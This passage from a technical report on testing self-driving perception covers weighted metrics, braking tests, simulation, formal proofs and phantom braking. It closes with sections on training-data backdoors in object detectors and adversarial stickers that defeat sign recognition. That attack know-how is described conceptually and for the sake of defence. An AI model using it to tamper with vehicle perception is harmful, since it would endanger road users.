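Reporting results separately for each group still counts two missed people in the same group equally, even if one is in the vehicle's path and the other is walking away from it. Several metrics try to correct this. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that standard measures do not suit driving and proposes versions of precision and recall that give dangerous objects more weight. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains how these weights are calculated. Each object gets three scores from 0 to 1, for its distance, whether its path will cross the vehicle's, and the time left before a collision. The object's criticality is a weighted sum of these scores. Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects found divided by the total criticality of all objects present.

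For example, one pedestrian in the road might have a criticality of 0.9 and nine on the pavement might have 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. Recogniser A finds everyone on the pavement and misses the person in the road. Its ordinary recall is 90%, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. Recogniser B finds the person in the road and only four of the others. Its ordinary recall is 50%, but its safety-weighted recall is 1.3/1.8, or 72%. A developer who ranks recognisers by ordinary recall would choose A.

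The weights are a judgement, however, and rely on where people seem to be going. A child standing still on the kerb gets a low score for crossing the vehicle's path until the child runs. Weighted recall is also an average, so a recogniser can make up for missing one person in the road by finding enough people elsewhere.

The planner-based metric PKL does not use such weights. According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it measures how far the planner's path changes when the planner receives the objects the recogniser reports instead of the true ones. Missing a parked car that would not have affected the path therefore does not affect the score. But the result depends on the planner. Uber's software at Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner with the same flaw might choose the same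 path whether or not the recogniser reported a person at the roadside, and the metric would then rate missing that person as harmless. Testers who use PKL should repeat the test whenever the planner changes.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* rates errors by the effort needed to avoid a collision, based on the positions the vehicle and the object could reach and not only on the object's current path. In one example from *nuScenes* data, a tracker reported an object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds when nothing was there. An ordinary count scores this the same as 39 scattered single-frame errors. The ratings cover only frames with errors, so testers still need an ordinary count to measure how often errors occur.

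Danger weights are most useful for comparing networks and deciding which failures to investigate first. They are less suitable as a pass mark, because a safety-weighted recall of 0.97 cannot be converted into missed people per thousand miles. A separate miss rate for people in the vehicle's path, reported with its own sample size, is easier to connect to a hazard analysis.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

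Testers cannot always collect as much normal driving data as the rule of three requires. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* tries to get more information from the available images by combining how often each kind of input occurs with how robust the network is to small changes in that input. This gives the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input.

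If driving is divided into cells, the overall failure rate is the sum over all cells of each cell's share of inputs times the failure rate within it. For example, a recogniser might fail on 0.1% of inputs in clear daylight (90% of driving), 1% at dusk (9% of driving) and 20% in fog (1% of driving). The overall rate is then 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.38%. Fog contributes more than half of the failures although it makes up only 1% of driving. A plain average of the three rates would be about 7%, which is far too high.

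The method uses much smaller cells than these, each a small neighbourhood of nearly identical images. It works in four steps:

1. Find the smallest difference between any two images with different labels, and make the cells small enough that all images in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often the vehicle will meet inputs from each cell, by smoothing the distribution of the images already collected.
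3. Change the images in a cell slightly at random, and count how often the network gets the label wrong.
4. Multiply and add, carrying the uncertainty of each estimate through to an upper bound on the total.

The space of possible photographs has too many cells to test them all. The researchers therefore compress each image into a few numbers (eight for their underwater vehicle's camera), use those numbers to estimate how common the image is, and test only a random selection of cells.

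Its most persuasive result comes from a small wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The researchers trained one network normally and another on deliberately distorted images to make it more robust. The second network's mAP on ordinary images was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the first, and the method indicated that the extra robustness might not have been worth the loss. A robustness test alone would have favoured the second network. The method also requires its users to state how often each kind of input occurs, which reporting accuracy alone does not.

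The estimate depends on seven stated assumptions, two of which are particularly risky for a self-driving vehicle. The first is that the collected images represent the vehicle's future driving, although developers often balance their images on purpose. The second is that the network does better than chance everywhere, which the method relies on when it takes the network's majority answer as the truth in cells with no labelled image. If the network consistently labels a certain kind of stop sign as a speed limit, the method will count those answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in regions where a network performs really badly, which are the regions where required behaviour is missing.

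One of the paper's artificial data sets shows how much the assumptions can matter. The method estimated a 0.83% chance of misclassification, with a 97.5% upper bound barely higher, but the same network misclassified 8.0% of separate test points. If those points came from the same distribution, their error rate also estimates that probability, and the nearly tenfold difference needs explaining. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty in the calculation but not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

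The method also covers only classification. The researchers leave tracking, box position and detection timing for later work, and they removed images with several labels before choosing the cell size. When a vehicle's recogniser misses a stop sign, it has often reported no box at all, so the method can currently support only one part of the argument for such a recogniser.

Testers can use the weighted sum and avoid small cells by dividing the ODD into a few conditions, driving enough independent approaches in each, and weighting the miss rates by each condition's share of driving. They can then publish the separate rates next to the total. In the example above, the total of 0.38% would pass a limit of 1 in 200, and only the separate rate for fog would show that the recogniser misses one sign in five there.

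## Finding the conditions in which recognition is lost

Testers can report a separate miss rate for a condition such as fog only if someone has thought of that condition. A recogniser may fail just as badly on signs half covered by branches or on people in reflective trousers, but a random sample of ordinary driving will rarely include enough of either to show it. Testers therefore also search for missing behaviour by listing the conditions that might matter, creating them in altered photographs, in simulation or on a test track, and checking which ones make the recogniser fail to produce the required output.

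### Six features and 1,728 combinations

Paterson and colleagues build this search into a requirement. MLR2 demands the same mAP as MLR1, at least 0.90, across the following features, which the developers draw up with experts on the ODD:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
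| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The levels must be defined with numbers before anyone can test against them. Two testers will disagree about what "medium" fog means, so the level should give a visibility distance, such as 200 metres. The table also doesn't specify whether glare comes from the sun or from headlamps, which determines whether a dark scene can have glare.

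MLR2 can be read in two ways, as SR1 could. If testers average the score over all 1,728 combinations, a recogniser could miss every sign in the 48 that combine high fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign, score 0.93 in the rest, and pass with an average of 0.904. If they require 0.90 in every combination, they need evidence for each. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss, so covering all 1,728 combinations takes about 5.2 million. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that is about 26 million miles of driving, even if every combination were equally common.

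Software testers reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. The six features have 183 such pairs, for example high rain with severe damage, and one test covers 15 of them. At least 16 tests are needed, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs and each test covers only one of those. Covering the pairs for the other features may take a few more. Sixteen tests at 3,000 approaches each come to 48,000 approaches.

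Using only 16 tests relies on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. Fog, light and hiding have 36 combinations, so 16 tests leave out at least 20. The combination of high fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign may well be one of these, although Paterson and colleagues single out fog, low light and obscured signs together as especially hard. Failures can also mask each other. If high fog alone is enough to stop the recogniser working, every test with high fog fails, and any pair of conditions that appears only in those tests, perhaps severe damage on a half-hidden sign, remains effectively untested.

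Finding a weak combination takes far fewer approaches than proving that a combination is safe. A recogniser that misses 20% of signs in some combination has only about a 1% chance of completing 20 approaches there without a miss. Running 20 approaches in each of the 1,728 combinations takes 34,560 approaches, compared with 48,000 for the 16-test design at 3,000 each. It would expose nearly every combination with a miss rate of 20% or more. Testers can then spend their long runs on the combinations that are common in the ODD. Most of the 34,560 approaches would have to be staged, simulated or made from existing photographs, so the method depends on how well those substitutes represent real approaches.

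### Reflective clothing

None of these designs can find a condition that is missing from the list. Paterson and colleagues' table describes signs. A similar table for pedestrians would probably have rows for weather, light and how much of the person is hidden, but few people would add a row for clothing that makes someone easier to see.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by car insurers, tested pedestrian crash prevention in three 2023 cars on a track (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) at night towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, and the crossing was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 46 of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 52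 of 59 and the Subaru Forester in one of 53.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips on its joints, whatever the lighting. Both cars had responded to the same dummy in plain black, at least when the crossing was lit. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% on average for the dummy in black. Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers wear something similar.

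Testing one feature at a time would have missed some of these results. On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow for any of the four outfits, so testing clothing only there would have shown no difference between them. At 10 lux, it cut its speed by 95% for white clothing but did not slow for the jacket or the strips. At 20 lux, the reduction for white clothing fell to 62%. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), the paper behind the IIHS page, nevertheless concludes that there was no evidence of more light making any system worse. Each condition was run at most three times, so the fall could be chance, but that is a reason to do more runs rather than to rule the effect out.

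These are driver-assistance systems, which brake at the last moment while a human drives, so the results do not measure the recogniser of a self-driving vehicle. They do not isolate a camera recogniser either, because two of the three systems also used radar. Kidd and Spivey could not tell why the two cars failed, but suggest that the strips broke up the human outline the software expected. A developer repeating the test should record the recogniser's output in every frame to find out whether the recogniser never reported the person or the braking software did not act on the report.

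The American motoring club AAA ran a similar test with newer cars and a full outfit of high-visibility shirt and trousers. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy at 40 km/h:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
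| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All cars | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

At night the total fell from 18 runs in 20 to 12. The Accord, which had avoided the dummy in all ten daytime runs, gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothing. Only the combination of darkness and reflective clothing produced a complete loss, and the average across cars hides it, since the bottom row alone suggests that the clothing helped slightly. The Tesla did slightly better at night than by day, so testers cannot assume that a car that passes in the harder-looking condition will also pass in the easier one. With only five runs per cell, small differences mean little. All four models had hit the dummy in every night run of AAA's 2019 tests, so results like these also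 go out of date quickly.

ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, tested six cars at night in 2026. It found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothing, then repeated the run at that speed with the dummy in reflective clothing. According to Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung's *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, every car avoided an adult in an ordinary safety vest, but nearly all detected an adult in standard reflective workwear far too late or not at all. All detected a child in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothes and carried a school bag.

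Comparing each car with itself is a good design because it removes differences in brakes and basic ability. But it also tests each car at its limit, where a small delay becomes a collision, so some failures might disappear at lower speeds. ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground, as on work trousers or a child's clothing, cause the failures, according to wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. That would explain why the vest caused no failures, and it fits the IIHS result for strips on the limbs. It does not explain why the CR-V also failed with the reflective jacket. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing, because it helps human drivers more than it harms emergency braking.

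If the requirement says "pedestrians", failing to recognise a person because of their reflective trousers is missing behaviour. Kidd and Spivey raise another possibility, that standard test dummies encourage narrow designs. IIHS's normal dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A developer who treats passing a test with these dummies as the goal has misunderstood the requirement "recognise pedestrians" as "recognise these dummies".

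### Rain and fog in a hall

ADAC also tested six cars in a weather hall, where engineers can produce the same rain and fog for every car. The cars drove at 30 km/h towards a crossing pedestrian dummy and towards a stationary vehicle. Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie* reports overall scores from 92% for a Mercedes CLA to 38% for a BYD Seal, and no car passed every scenario. A Tesla with only cameras scored 78%, and a Nio with cameras, radar and lidar scored 88%. These scores are again for whole driver-assistance systems, so they combine recognition with the decision to brake.

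Dense fog caused the most failures. The Mercedes still stopped for obstacles in dense fog, but in light fog with rain it began to brake for a crossing pedestrian and then stopped braking. It would have passed a test that covered only the extremes of each feature, so testers need to include intermediate levels too. They also need to watch the whole approach, because the Mercedes recognised the pedestrian at first.

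Some failures call for narrowing the ODD rather than improving the recogniser. According to Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes*, the Nio reacted too little or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres. A car at 30 km/h that brakes gently after a 1-second delay needs about 20 metres to stop, so a camera that sees only 20 metres ahead leaves no margin, even with a perfect recogniser. The vehicle has to drive more slowly in such fog, or not at all.

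### Altering real photographs

Software can add fog to a million photographs overnight, while a test hall can produce a few dozen scenes a day. Standard corruption benchmarks for image recognition apply about 15 effects, such as blur, noise, snow and fog, at five strengths each, so each test image yields about 75 altered ones. Testers then average the scores on the altered images and often divide by the score on the originals.

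The ratio can mislead because it doesn't show how high the scores are. A recogniser that falls from 0.60 to 0.45 keeps 75% of its score, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.63 keeps only 70% but scores higher in both conditions. The average can also hide a large drop in score under one effect, and the usual 15 effects include neither rain nor darkness. Making 75 versions of one photograph does not increase the number of independent approaches, because every version shows the same sign.

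Paterson and colleagues aim to show that the recogniser spots stop signs in fog as well as a highly competent human driver. They use altered images to find the limit of its performance rather than the average. Their method, DeepCert, adds increasing amounts of fog, measured by a number ε, until the recogniser no longer meets MLR1. In their illustrative plot, the mAP falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. They argue that the recogniser meets the robustness requirement if normal driving never produces that much fog. However, the plot compares the recogniser with a threshold of 0.90, not with a driver, so testers would have to show people the same foggy images to support the original aim.

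The limit also has to be converted into metres of visibility before it can be applied to the road. Suppose ε is the share of grey mixed into every pixel, so that at 0.5 every object loses half its contrast. Real fog takes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones. The share that remains at distance *d* is e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% remains. A sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. With visibility of 100 metres, the same sign keeps only 9% of its contrast, while a sign 20 metres away keeps 55%. A recogniser that works for ε up to 0.5 could therefore miss every sign at 80 metres in fog that drivers meet every autumn. Software can draw fog properly if it has the distance to each object, but plain photographs do not record distance.

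Effects on the image can also be linked, as when low light requires a longer exposure and so increases motion blur. A camera that shows a stop sign 19 pixels wide at 80 metres has about 35 pixels per degree. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second and the shutter stays open for 2 milliseconds in daylight, the image blurs by about 1.4 pixels. At night the shutter may need to stay open for 20 milliseconds, which increases the blur to 14 pixels, three quarters of the width of the sign. Software that darkens a sharp daytime photograph omits this blur. The recogniser may then pass separate tests for darkness and blur but fail on an ordinary bend at night.

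### Showing that a simulator is realistic

A simulator can vary the whole scene, including where people walk and how the car moves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ask developers to specify and justify what each kind of simulation is for. Simulation with a stand-in for the recogniser is suitable for checking the numbers in a requirement, but it cannot show when the real recogniser will miss something. For that, the simulator must generate camera images that are realistic in the ways that affect what the network recognises.

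Developers also have to establish confidence in the simulation, including the software that runs it and its model of the vehicle under test. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers sometimes adjust the vehicle's behaviour to suit the simulator, and must then justify using the results for the unadjusted vehicle. They also want tests to be repeatable, since a failure that appears in one run but not the next is hard to investigate or count.

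The direct way to check simulated images is to run the same scenes on a track and in the simulator and compare the recogniser's output. The scenes should include known failures. In AAA's tests, the Accord avoided the dummy in every daytime run, but never at night when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. A simulator meant for such a car should reproduce both results, but one that draws reflective strips as pale fabric would probably show a pedestrian the car can detect. Real strips send headlamp light straight back towards the car, so they appear far brighter than the cloth around them.

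A single figure for agreement between the simulator and the track is not enough. Suppose testers run 200 scenes in both, and the recogniser fails in 10 of them on the track. A simulator in which it never fails would agree with the track 95% of the time but reveal none of those failures. Testers should report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and, separately, the share of simulated failures that also occur on the track. The first matters more for safety. Even if the simulator reproduces all 10 real failures, it could still miss up to about 26% of such failures, at 95% confidence. The comparison also holds only for the conditions tested, so a match in dry weather does not show that the simulator is accurate in fog.

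### What a mathematical proof covers

Tests with photographs, in simulators and in halls check only individual cases, and the Mercedes that passed in dense fog but failed in lighter fog with rain shows that a failure can lie between them. A proof can cover every case in a range. The most common kind of proof concerns local robustness, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines for a network that gives an image one label. The network is locally robust at an image if the correct label gets the highest score for every version of that image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

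*FocusBranch* (2026) deals with a different kind of change, in which only a limited number of pixels are altered. A proof of this kind guarantees that the label stays the same whichever pixels they are. Testing cannot replace the proof, because there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten pixels in an image of 52 by 52, even before considering their colours. Someone who alters an image to deceive a network has the same freedom to choose which pixels to change.

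The proof computes bounds on the results the network can produce. Suppose one step computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest *a* and the largest *b* give the lowest possible result, 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9. If the label changes only when the result falls below zero, the proof is complete for this step, without trying any individual values. Bounds can be wider than the true range, however. If two neurons both carry the same value *x*, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but bounds that treat the two separately give a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer until the bounds can no longer exclude a wrong label, even when the network would never give one. Verification programs then split the range into smaller cases and bound each one, but the number of cases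 can become unmanageable. Hard properties often cannot be verified within a reasonable computing budget, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* acknowledges.

Formal proofs are harder for a recogniser than for a network that outputs one label because, as *LipSSD* (July 2026) points out, a recogniser outputs a varying number of boxes. A proof for a stop sign has to show that some box keeps its score above the threshold, keeps the class "stop sign", stays close enough to the sign and survives the removal of duplicates. Some researchers have bounded the worst IoU that a change to the image can cause, but only for networks that locate a single object. *LipSSD* describes formal proofs as not yet applicable to large recognisers and data sets.

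*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an annual competition for verification programs. One of the test networks is a recogniser based on YOLO, a widely used family of designs, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. It takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, about 1/770 as many pixels as a 1920 by 1080 frame. If a full frame were shrunk to that width, a stop sign 80 metres away would be half a pixel wide. The network outputs 845 boxes, and the programs try to prove that at least one still finds the same object, with a high enough score, after any small change to the image.

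That property guards only against missing behaviour, since it permits any number of new false boxes. It applies to the network's raw output, so it does not cover the step that removes duplicate boxes.

Researchers have also started to study more realistic changes. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) proves that predicted landmark positions on an object stay within a tolerance when patches of the image change. The share of images with a successful proof hardly fell as more background patches changed, but it dropped quickly when the patches covered the object. Proofs are therefore hardest to get for partly hidden objects, where testers most want them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses homographies, the geometric changes between two views of a flat surface such as a sign.

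Median smoothing is a different approach that works on a large network without changing it. It runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the median box. *LipSSD* notes that this gives guarantees on both the position and the class, as long as the total change to the image stays within a set limit. If each frame needs 1,000 noisy copies, the vehicle must run the network 30,000 times a second for a camera at 30 frames a second.

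Even a successful proof for one frame doesn't cover the next frame as the car approaches a sign. The edge of a white letter on a red sign shifts by a pixel between frames, and the values there change from red to white, far more than a typical ε allows. Bloomfield and colleagues go further, arguing that robustness around single images is no evidence that the system is robust, and that some vision networks may never be verifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

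Proofs about one realistic condition, such as fog, avoid part of this objection. For each image in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that no amount of fog below some ε changes the label, including amounts between those that a series of tests would try. However, the proof covers only fog as the software draws it and the signs in the photographs. For the bounding boxes, Paterson and colleagues have to use a separate method that handles only small variations in the image.

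## Looking for behaviour that nobody asked for

Testers use fog proofs, altered photographs and track tests to look for conditions in which the recogniser fails to do something it should, usually report a real sign or person. Testers who use only these methods can learn very little about what else the network does.

Suppose testers check the requirement "report stop signs" with 10,000 photographs of stop signs. A network that also reports every red restaurant signboard as a stop sign gets a perfect score if no photograph contains a signboard, because the unrequested output never occurs in the test. A network that responds to the post and ignores the plate also gets a perfect score if every sign in the set stands on a post, because its outputs are correct and the test records only outputs. Adding more photographs of the same kind would reveal neither fault.

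Dstl advises assurance teams to try to make a system misbehave, and warns that a team that finds no evidence against the system probably hasn't looked hard enough. There are fewer detailed instructions for doing this. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, a page of guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, notes that deviations from required behaviour are often harder to identify in learned systems because their behaviour is hard to explain, but its "Practical guidance" entry is "To be determined".

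### Braking for nothing

A false detection that lasts more than a few frames can make the vehicle brake with nothing in front of it, which drivers call phantom braking. US regulators have recorded several cases, all involving driver-assistance systems. In most of them, nobody has shown that a camera network reported something that wasn't there.

The closest example of behaviour that nobody asked for is sudden braking in Tesla cars. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, began investigating 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers using cruise control or Autopilot complained that the car suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², slightly harder than the gentle stop assumed for a stop sign. Many complaints described fast, sunny roads with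 shadows on them. According to NHTSA's closing document (2026), some of Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

A camera network that mistook shadows for obstacles would explain this pattern, but NHTSA did not establish what the software had detected. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because it had found no collisions and judged the danger low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The fall in reports is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, since NHTSA also noted that complaints had coincided with a recall and press coverage.

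The Honda cases involve more harm, and their cause is less clear. In April 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of about 3 million CR-V and Accord cars after reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unexpected emergency braking, according to Carrier Management (2024). The complaint site's entry, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002*, lists the problem under camera, radar and software. NHTSA (2025) then opened a similar analysis of 295,125 Insight and Passport cars, with three alleged crashes. Neither analysis appears to have ended by early December 2026.

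In both cases Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits, while many owners reported that dealers had called the braking normal. If the dealers were right, the cars met Honda's requirement, and an assessor should question that requirement before questioning the network. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reports that a jury found for Honda in a class action over some of the same models. Honda had argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily legally defective. The verdict did not establish why the cars braked.

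Hyundai did trace its problem to the front camera's software, and recalled 421,078 cars in May 2026. The company had 376 reports, four of them about crashes in which a following car hit the Hyundai from behind. However, its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), attributes the problem to conservative tuning that made the car brake earlier than drivers expected, and does not mention a neural network. It describes oversensitivity to objects that were close, so these were probably not false detections. This looks more like a misunderstood requirement about when to brake.

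Radar can cause phantom braking too. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks in November 2026. Their radar software had reverted to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left, so a truck could brake for a vehicle in the next lane. NHTSA's investigation of Freightliner trucks, opened in 2023, was still active that month, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

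*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out the American standard for emergency braking. It includes two false-activation tests, which can detect wrongful braking in the two situations they cover. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the standard's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

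Developers can look for false detections without waiting for complaints. They can run the recogniser on recordings labelled as having no stop signs, sort the reported "stop signs" by score, and have people check the highest-scoring ones. Each is either a false detection or a real sign that somebody forgot to label. Adding the images with false detections to the training data as background usually removes those errors, though the retrained network may make new ones.

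By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one false stop-sign detection per 10,000 miles takes about 30,000 miles of driving without one. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, could still have 1,200 false detections a year. These would cluster in certain places, because a billboard that the network mistakes for a stop sign will probably cause the same error whenever a car using that network passes it.

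### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

A network that finds stop signs by their posts has learned an accidental cue, a feature that happened to appear with the object in the training images. Dstl warns that an algorithm may learn any relationship in the data, including unwanted ones. The cue causes no errors until it appears without the object, or the object appears without it. Developers have three main ways to look for such cues before that happens.

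A saliency map colours the pixels that contributed most to a score. The simplest kind measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, but this fails when the score is at its maximum. Suppose the score is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, where *a* is the strength of the octagon in the image and *b* the strength of the post. In a clear photograph both are 1, so the uncapped sum is 2, and a small change to either leaves the score at 1 and the map blank.

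A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image, gradually brightening it into the photograph, and adding up each feature's contribution along the way. In the example, the score rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the brightening, with the octagon and the post contributing equally, so each gets 0.5 and the map shows that the network is using the post.

To build a concept probe, developers record the values in one layer of the network for images with and without posts, then find the weighted sum of those values that best separates the two groups. Good separation shows that the layer contains information about posts, but not that the network uses it. To test that, developers shift the values in the direction the probe associates with posts and check whether the stop-sign score rises. Probes can test only for concepts that somebody has thought of.

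Edited images test the dependence directly, but developers need to make two edits. With the capped score above, erasing the post leaves the score at 1, which on its own would suggest that the post doesn't matter. Erasing the plate and leaving the post also leaves the score at 1, which shows that the network will report a stop sign at a bare post.

Developers also need a control, because erasing part of a photograph leaves traces that may disturb the network. Suppose a recogniser finds 490 of 500 signs in the original photographs, 405 after the developers erase the signs' posts, and 485 after they erase a same-sized piece of hedge instead. About five of the 85 lost signs are then probably due to the editing, and the other 80 to the missing posts.

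People often find explanations less helpful than these examples imply. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) compared several ways of explaining the errors of two classification networks. In 28% of cases, the software experts who answered its 48 questionnaires found none of the explanations useful. Methods that highlight parts of the input and methods that describe it by broader features gave different explanations of the same error, so a developer who uses only one kind may miss the cause.

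The thesis also includes an experiment with a simulated self-driving car. Zohdinasab's software generates driving scenes and places them on a grid whose axes are features people can name, which could include how sharply the road bends. The cells where the car fails show which combinations of features cause trouble. Because each simulation is slow, a fast approximate model first predicts which scenes are worth running. The search produced failures in the chosen cells, and retraining on those scenes improved the driving on combinations that developers had overlooked. The grid can show, for example, that failures tend to happen on sharp bends, but not which pixels the network was responding to, so developers would still need edited images to find a cue the network had learned by accident.

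Once developers know the cue, they can usually weaken its effect by adding training images in which the cue and the object appear separately, such as signs on walls and cables, and posts without signs. Developers cannot estimate how many cues remain, because each method examines only the images or concepts chosen for it.

### Responses planted during training

Someone who can alter the training data or training software can plant a backdoor in the network. The network then behaves normally until a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the scene, when it responds as the attacker chose. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, study backdoors that make a recogniser either give an object with the trigger a class the attacker chose or leave it out of the output. Attackers can also make a network report objects that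 do not exist (*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, 2026).

Normal test images contain no triggers, so a tampered network passes them just as a clean one would. Checking the training data helps, but finding rare tampering takes a large sample. If one image in 1,000 is tampered with, a random check of 300 images has a 26% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 images to reach 95%. The checker also has to recognise the tampering. A missing box on a pedestrian looks like an ordinary labelling mistake, and even well-known street datasets have plenty of those. Some attacks make the network miss objects without any change to the labels.

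Tampering with data alone may be less effective than early papers suggested. Dunnett and colleagues describe later work in which attacks meant to change an object's class often left a second box with the original label. In the same work, attacks meant to hide objects did not do so reliably, even with extreme amounts of tampered data. Attacks that altered the loss calculation during training worked reliably. An assessor should therefore ask who could change the training software as well as who could change the images. Dstl recommends configuration control for the data, which means recording every authorised change and protecting against unauthorised ones. The same control should cover the software.

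Dunnett and colleagues also propose a way to repair a network that may already be compromised, using only the network and a small set of clean images. For each object, the software searches for a slight change to the pixels inside the object's bounding box that makes the network miss the object or misclassify it, whichever is easier. A tampered network has learned to associate certain patterns with the wrong answer, so the search tends to find changes that exploit this association. The software then retrains the network to give the right class on the altered image. It applies an extra penalty only to the predictions for that object, because the ordinary loss also counts thousands of background predictions, which would dilute the correction.

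In tests on everyday photographs and traffic signs, the repair reduced the success of attacks more than methods designed for image classification did, and the network still detected real objects. The method does not cover triggers that make the network detect objects in an empty background, such as a stop sign where there is none.

Other defences scan a finished network for triggers. One of them, ODSCAN, fails if the attack is not tied to a particular pair of classes, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection*. Another kind of defence distorts each image slightly and looks for detections that stay the same, since a trigger can keep a detection from changing. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that many defences designed for networks that label a whole image work less well or fail on recognisers. All the published success rates come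 from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, so a developer can't use them to calculate the chance that an unknown backdoor remains.

### Patterns and words in the scene

An attacker who cannot reach the training process can still put something in front of the camera. Researchers have designed stickers that stop a network from detecting a sign, posters that make it detect a sign that is not there, and printed clothing that lowers its "pedestrian" score. They usually compute these patterns by adjusting them repeatedly until the score changes as they want. The resulting behaviour is unexpected because the requirements don't include ignoring a stop sign when it has certain coloured patches on it. Random photographs almost never contain such patterns, so testers have to create them.

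Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in early 2025, tested the threat on four commercial car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They put stickers from earlier studies on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Because the manufacturers keep their networks secret, the team designed the stickers against public research networks, where the stickers worked 60% to 99% of the time.

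Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, 28 had no effect on the car. The other two apparently worked every time, which gives the overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%. The low average should not reassure owners, because a sticker might always work on their car, and Wang and colleagues do not identify the models. An attacker who could study the car's own network might also succeed more often.

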